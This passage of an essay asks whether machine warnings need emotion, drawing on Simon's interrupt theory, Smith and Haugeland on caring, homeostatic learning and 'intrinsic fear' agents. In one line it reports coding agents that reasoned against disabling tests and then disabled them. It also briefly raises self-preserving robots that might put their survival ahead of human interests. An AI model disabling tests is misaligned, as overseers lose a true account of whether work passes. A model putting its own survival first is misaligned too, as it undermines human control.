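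Emotion also depends on an earlier selection. A person fears the bomb because they have recognised it as dangerous, just as Claude had to recognise the overdose before its "terrified" vector could activate. De Sousa could plausibly answer that fear starts with a crude cue, such as a loud noise, and then guides a more careful search. But a crude cue can also start a search in a machine.

### Interruption without feeling

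Twenty years before de Sousa's book, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon described in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) how a machine might do this. He started with a processor that works on one goal at a time. It can serve several needs by queuing them, but a queue is no use in an emergency. If the kitchen catches fire while someone is writing a letter, they need to deal with the fire before finishing the letter.

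The processor therefore needs an interrupt system. Some process has to keep checking for urgent conditions while the main work continues. It must also be able to set the current goal aside, either permanently or until the emergency is over. Simon thought the triggers in people include sudden noises, bodily needs and memories that cause anxiety. Thirst, for example, grows with every hour without water and interrupts other activities once it passes a threshold.

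Simple interrupts already existed in 1967. EPAM, a computer model of rote learning, could stop working on one syllable when the next one appeared.

Sudden events also arouse the body and produce feelings, but Simon largely left these effects out of his theory. He thought the evidence showed that arousal is a result of the interruption, not its cause. For instance, animals still showed normal emotional behaviour after losing many of the connections between the brain and the nerves that produce arousal. Simon assumed that feelings come after arousal, when a person senses it. If so, the interruption can take effect before the person feels anything.

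Simon's theory also explains how warnings can do harm. An inexperienced cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, and needs to do so less with practice. But if interruptions keep coming, a person can't finish responding to the first. The maze-trained language model had a similar problem when it repeatedly broke off sound reasoning to look for errors it couldn't locate.

An interrupt can let a warning take over without any feeling. But this doesn't settle whether warnings need affect, because Simon called the interrupt mechanism "emotion". Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place their theory in the same tradition, which links emotions to interruptions and conflicts among goals. Someone who thinks warnings need affect could accept everything Simon wrote and conclude that any machine with a good interrupt system has emotions.

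### Does the error matter to the system?

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that, on his view, they have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge that self. Haugeland also thought that real thinkers are committed to getting things right and willing to give up even a familiar way of understanding the world if it fails.

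Brian Cantwell Smith, another philosopher, developed a similar argument in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Applied to warnings, it goes roughly like this:

1. An error is a mismatch between the world and a system's representation of it.
2. To treat something as an error, a system must distinguish the world from its representation and defer to the world when they conflict.
3. It can do this only if the difference matters to it.
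4. Nothing matters to existing computers.
5. Existing computers can therefore react to errors but can't treat them *as* errors.

Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes Smith's example of a computer copying a file to a USB stick. Just before copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick. The computer copies the file anyway, because its instruction refers to whatever is in the drive. A programmer could make it check the stick's serial number, but a better trickster could copy the number too. A perfect copy would also fool a person, but the person understands that one particular stick was the right one and, after learning about the swap, would count the copying as a mistake.

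A smoke alarm that responds to burnt toast has the same limitation. It detects smoke as its designers intended, so it hasn't malfunctioned. Its warning is false only by the standard of the people who wanted to know about fires. Haugeland thought that purely biological accounts of meaning also failed to distinguish a malfunction from a misrepresentation.

This argument could be right about what it takes to understand an error and still not show that unfeeling alarms are unreliable. In Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland draws a related distinction between his own point, that early language programs failed in practice, and the philosopher John Searle's, that they wouldn't have understood anything even if they had worked perfectly. A pilot can rely on a receiver to warn of a wrong position even if the receiver doesn't understand what "wrong" means.

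Smith did worry about practical failures. Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his fear that in situations that require "genuine judgment", people will rely on machines that calculate well. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, replies that Smith's idea of judgment is highly idealised. It might be a good standard for intelligence, but it doesn't make clear when people should or shouldn't use AI.

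The practical version of the argument is strongest where a system detects an error and does nothing about it. Some coding agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them anyway, which looks very much like not caring. Detecting an error takes information about what has gone wrong. Caring about it involves giving that information priority over other goals, and perhaps also having feelings about it. A rule that blocked the agents from submitting work with disabled tests would give the information priority without requiring the agents to feel anything.

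But a rule of this kind covers only the cases its author thought of. An engineer who cares about safety might decide that a navigation receiver tolerates too large an altitude error, and tighten the limit. The receiver will never do this itself, but a machine with a broad goal, such as keeping the aircraft safe, might. Having such a goal may or may not mean that safety *matters* to the machine, but this needn't affect how well it searches for gaps in its own alarms.

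Warnings could require caring, as Smith claims, without requiring affect. He rejected the idea that reason is detached from the world and that emotion supplies all the commitment. Mitchell quotes his description of judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment". A system could in principle meet this standard without feeling uneasy.

### Borrowed concern

Someone impressed by Smith's argument could say that reliable alarms work only because people already care about the outcomes. Engineers decide which outcomes count as faults, label the examples and set the threshold. On this view, the receiver extends human concern as a telescope extends human sight, so it isn't an example of a warning without affect.

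Concern enters mainly through costs. Suppose a detector estimates that the probability of a fault is $p$. If $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of missing a fault and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of a false alarm, raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a fault in an aircraft is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1%. If hiding a real message is nine times as bad as letting an advertisement through, a spam filter should hide a message only when the probability that it is spam exceeds 90%. The designer can't get these ratios from the probability estimate, because they depend on how much someone wants a safe landing or wants to read their email.

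But the stakes affect only where the threshold goes. A detector's AUROC is the same whether a missed fault wastes a dollar or kills someone. Human concern can lead engineers to build a better detector, but the detector doesn't need to share that concern to separate faulty cases from normal ones.

People's standards also come from outside them. Nobody chooses how much heat their hand can bear before it hurts; evolution, which has no concern for anyone's welfare, largely set that threshold. Pain does protect the person who feels it, whereas the receiver's alarm protects the passengers. That is a reason to say that the burn is bad for the person and the navigation error isn't bad for the receiver, but it doesn't make the receiver less accurate.

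The argument from borrowed concern therefore supports a weaker claim, that someone must care about an outcome before anybody builds an alarm for it. If passengers face a new danger, the old thresholds won't change on their own, and a person or another system has to detect that they no longer fit.

### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) suggest giving machines a stake of their own. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without saying whose goals they are. Living things have to keep conditions such as temperature and energy within the range they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. Anything that pushes these conditions out of range is bad for the organism itself. According to Man and Damasio, feelings express how well this regulation is going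 and help guide behaviour. They propose that a machine that had to maintain itself in a similar way might come to care about what it does.

In a branch of AI called reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a homeostatic version in 2014. In its simplest form, the reward is the amount by which an action brings an internal quantity closer to its ideal level:

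$$r = |H^* - H_{\text{before}}| - |H^* - H_{\text{after}}|$$

Suppose a robot's ideal battery level is 80%, and its reward is the amount by which charging reduces the gap to that level. Charging from 50% to 70% reduces the gap from 30 points to 10, so the reward is +20. Charging from 75% to 95% adds the same 20 points but widens the gap from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10. The robot can therefore treat the same event as good or bad depending on its current needs. A program can do this arithmetic whether or not its survival depends on a battery, so the formula doesn't guarantee that anything is at stake.

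Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, make this criticism of earlier homeostatic designs, in which programmers picked an arbitrary variable and told the system to keep it within a range. They tried to build a network whose mistakes would damage its ability to learn. The network reads handwritten digits. Digits from 5 to 9 raise its learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example, and digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate.

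At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network can "ingest" the digit it has just read or reject it. Ingesting an 8, for example, would raise a learning rate of 0.005 to 0.0055. To decide, the network trains a simulated copy of itself on its most recent images at each rate, and ingests the digit only if the copy with the new rate classifies those images better.

Man and colleagues then kept changing the meanings of the labels. For example, they might swap the labels for 0 and 9, so that every image of a 0 counted as a 9 and vice versa. With few or no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. When a swap happened every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. It had raised its learning rate, which helped it replace outdated associations. It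 also tended to keep the rate high after swaps became rarer, which may have made it less accurate when the labels were stable.

This is a simple warning signal. When something changes and recent performance suffers, the network adjusts. But the experiment doesn't show that vulnerability produced the benefit. In Man and colleagues' pseudocode, the learning rate moves in the direction set by the digit the network predicts, even if that prediction is wrong. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, it tries a higher rate instead of a lower one, and it still accepts the change only if the trial goes well. The digits therefore suggest which way to adjust the rate. A network that tested a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate might do just as well with nothing at stake.

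Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose learning rate drifted randomly, but not with this simpler alternative or with standard methods of adjusting the rate, such as Adam. They argue that the standard methods are poorly suited to a changing world because they rely on outdated information. That may be true, but it needs to be tested.

Real vulnerability could even make a warning less reliable. Man and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerable learner's mistakes can accumulate and impair its later decisions. A monitor that gets worse as the system around it fails may stop working when people need it most. For this reason, engineers often keep a safety monitor separate from the equipment it checks.

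### Artificial fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tried to stop artificial agents from repeating disastrous mistakes by giving them something like fear. Their agents used a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Once such an agent learns to avoid a disaster, examples of the disaster become rare in its training data. The agent can then forget the danger, return to it and have to learn to avoid it again.

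Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model. The designers define what counts as a catastrophe, and the system stores the last few situations before each one as examples of danger. The fear model learns to distinguish these from safe situations. Its estimate of the danger, $F$, reduces the value that the agent learns for an action:

$$\text{value} = \text{reward} + \text{best expected future value} - \lambda F$$

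The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily danger counts. In the game Adventure Seeker, the agent earns more the higher it climbs on a hill, but dies if it goes over the edge. Lipton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 40. Suppose a step near the top earns 0.9, the expected future value is 50 and $F$ is 0.5. The step is worth 0.9 + 50 − (40 × 0.5) = 30.9. If a lower position earns 0.7 and has the same expected future value, but its $F$ is only 0.01, it is worth 0.7 + 50 − (40 × 0.01) = 50.3, so the agent learns to prefer it.

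| Game | Effect of adding the fear model |
|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | agents stopped dying within 14 attempts; ordinary agents kept dying periodically |
| Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | far better performance |
| Seaquest | higher score, but a similar number of deaths |
| Asteroids | higher score and fewer deaths |
| Freeway | learned to score; the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed |

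The warning had to come early enough. In Cart-Pole, when the fear model learned from only the last five moves before a fall, it sometimes gave no warning until the pole could no longer be saved. Agents did better when they received intermediate danger estimates further in advance. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing an ordinary agent its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, but this didn't help.

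They also proved that the penalty need not reduce the agent's reward much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best strategy enters dangerous situations with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, an accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon$ = 1 in 10,000, the reduction is at most 0.004.

In this design, $F$ detects danger and $\lambda$ determines how much the danger matters. The fear model learned to detect danger from experience with catastrophes, but people chose $\lambda$ and defined what counted as a catastrophe. The Seaquest results illustrate why both detection and weighting are necessary. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have had a strong incentive to accept deaths in exchange for points. If so, a more accurate danger estimate alone might not have saved it.

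Calling the penalty "fear" doesn't change the calculation. The gains could come entirely from telling the agent which situations precede a catastrophe and keeping examples of them. The fear model also differs from fear in Simon's sense because it doesn't interrupt anything. It changes the values the agent learns during training, and the agent then takes the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves.

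In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent experiment that gives an agent a warning about dangers it has never experienced. An agent learns nothing from dying if the game ends without a penalty. Young animals can learn to fear something from their parents, so the researchers gave the agent a few sequences of images that represented a parent's experience of danger. A memory network compares the agent's latest situations with the stored sequences. The more closely they match, the larger the penalty.

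Sanchez and colleagues report that the agent learned to avoid deadly situations in Sidewalk, a simulated environment where it sees only part of its surroundings. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders. This fits the usual trade-off between missing dangers and raising false alarms.

This design also exposes a gap in the argument that a system needs something to lose for its warnings to work. A creature can't learn from its own death, even though its life is at stake. Its information about deadly dangers has to come from a parent, inherited instincts or less serious accidents, and a machine can use this kind of information too.

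To find out whether affect itself helps, researchers could give two agents the same danger estimate. One would learn from it through a fear penalty, and the other would follow a rule such as "never take an action with an estimated danger above 10%". If the agent with the fear penalty did better, the way it used the estimate would matter, and if both did equally well, the estimate would explain the benefit. These experiments didn't include such a comparison. Even if they had, a defender of affect might say that the rule was also a form of fear.

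### A dilemma about definition

That reply leads to a dilemma. If affect is any signal that treats some states as bad and changes what the whole system does, almost any effective alarm involves affect. The claim that warnings require affect is then nearly true by definition, and we learn little from it about how machines or people work. If affect has to be bodily or felt, the claim is much more interesting, but simple detectors seem to refute it. Philosophers have no agreed definition that would settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theorists have treated emotions as experiences, evaluations or motivations, and that every approach appears to face counterexamples.

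A third option is to define affect as a lasting state that reorganises many processes at once. Goldenberg and Gross want evidence of this kind before they will attribute emotions to language models, and they think even a group of people can have such a state. When a group faces a common threat, its shared attention narrows and its decisions speed up, although it has no single body. Under their definition, not every alarm counts as an emotion, but a system doesn't need flesh or consciousness to have one.

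Three examples show how much depends on the definition. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room falls to 17. A fault detector, like the one on the boiler, alerts an operator when a gauge reading looks wrong. An imaginary AI agent that writes software combines failed tests, unusual inputs and disagreements among its own answers into one estimate of the chance that its recent work is wrong. When the estimate rises above 30%, the agent stops everything it is doing, refuses new tasks and rechecks its work until the estimate falls below 10%.

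| System | Bodily or felt state? | System-wide signal that something is bad? | Lasting change to many processes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no sign of one | arguably yes | no |
| Fault detector | no sign of one | doubtful | no |
| Agent that stops all work | no sign of one | yes | yes |

The thermostat is a difficult case for the broad definition of affect. It controls only one thing, so a signal that turns on the heating changes the whole system's behaviour. Counting this as affect would make affect so common that engineers wouldn't need to worry about leaving it out. But if the thermostat is excluded, perhaps because it doesn't *evaluate* the cold, then a system can reliably respond to a problem without affect.

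The fault detector is a better counterexample because its purpose is to warn. It sends a message and carries on measuring, without reorganising itself. A defender could count the operator as part of the system, since the message may alarm the operator into stopping the machine. That larger system would contain affect, but the detector found the fault before the operator felt anything.

The agent that stops all work comes closest to having functional affect. Many kinds of evidence feed into one state, which changes everything the agent does and lasts until the problem seems to be over. If such a state counts as affect, programmers can add affect to an agent with a few lines of code. Otherwise, the agent is evidence that a system can have the control functions of a warning emotion without the emotion.

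In either case, the stopping rule doesn't improve the agent's ability to detect errors. If a programmer removed the rule and had the agent log its estimate instead, then for the same pieces of work, the estimate would still separate good from bad equally well. The agent would keep making mistakes despite the accurate warnings in the log. So even under the broad definition, affect is necessary only for responding to an error, and a fault detector can respond in a much more limited way.

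The most defensible claim that warnings require affect may therefore be a conditional one based on Simon's argument. A system with many goals, limited capacity and urgent deadlines needs some way to let a serious problem override its other work. This need leaves open whether the system has a body, feelings or anything to lose. A detector with one job doesn't need such a mechanism, because it has no other work to override.

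### What each definition implies for moral status

These definitions also have different moral consequences. If affect is only a control signal, having it gives a system no obvious claim to moral concern, since thermostats have control signals too. A bodily definition doesn't establish such a claim either, because a robot could regulate its temperature without feeling hot. But if affect means conscious feeling, an alarm that works by being unpleasant could cause suffering every time it goes off.

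*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that stores an emotional tag with each memory and reuses it in similar situations, much as a somatic marker is supposed to work. Borotschnig argues that such a system could behave emotionally without being conscious, as an "affective zombie". He holds that a being must be aware of its own emotional states to have moral standing, and that affect and consciousness are not enough without this awareness. He thinks the proposed AI is too simple to have it. People who think any conscious experience matters morally would require less.

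Building machines as Damasio proposes carries more moral risk than building an ordinary fault detector. If vulnerability did give machines something to lose, people could harm them, and the machines might put their own survival ahead of human interests. Man and colleagues acknowledge the danger of robots that try to preserve themselves. As a solution, they discuss giving the robots more feelings so that they can empathise with others, but this would also give the robots more ways to suffer. These risks are a good reason to choose a detector without feelings when it works just as well.
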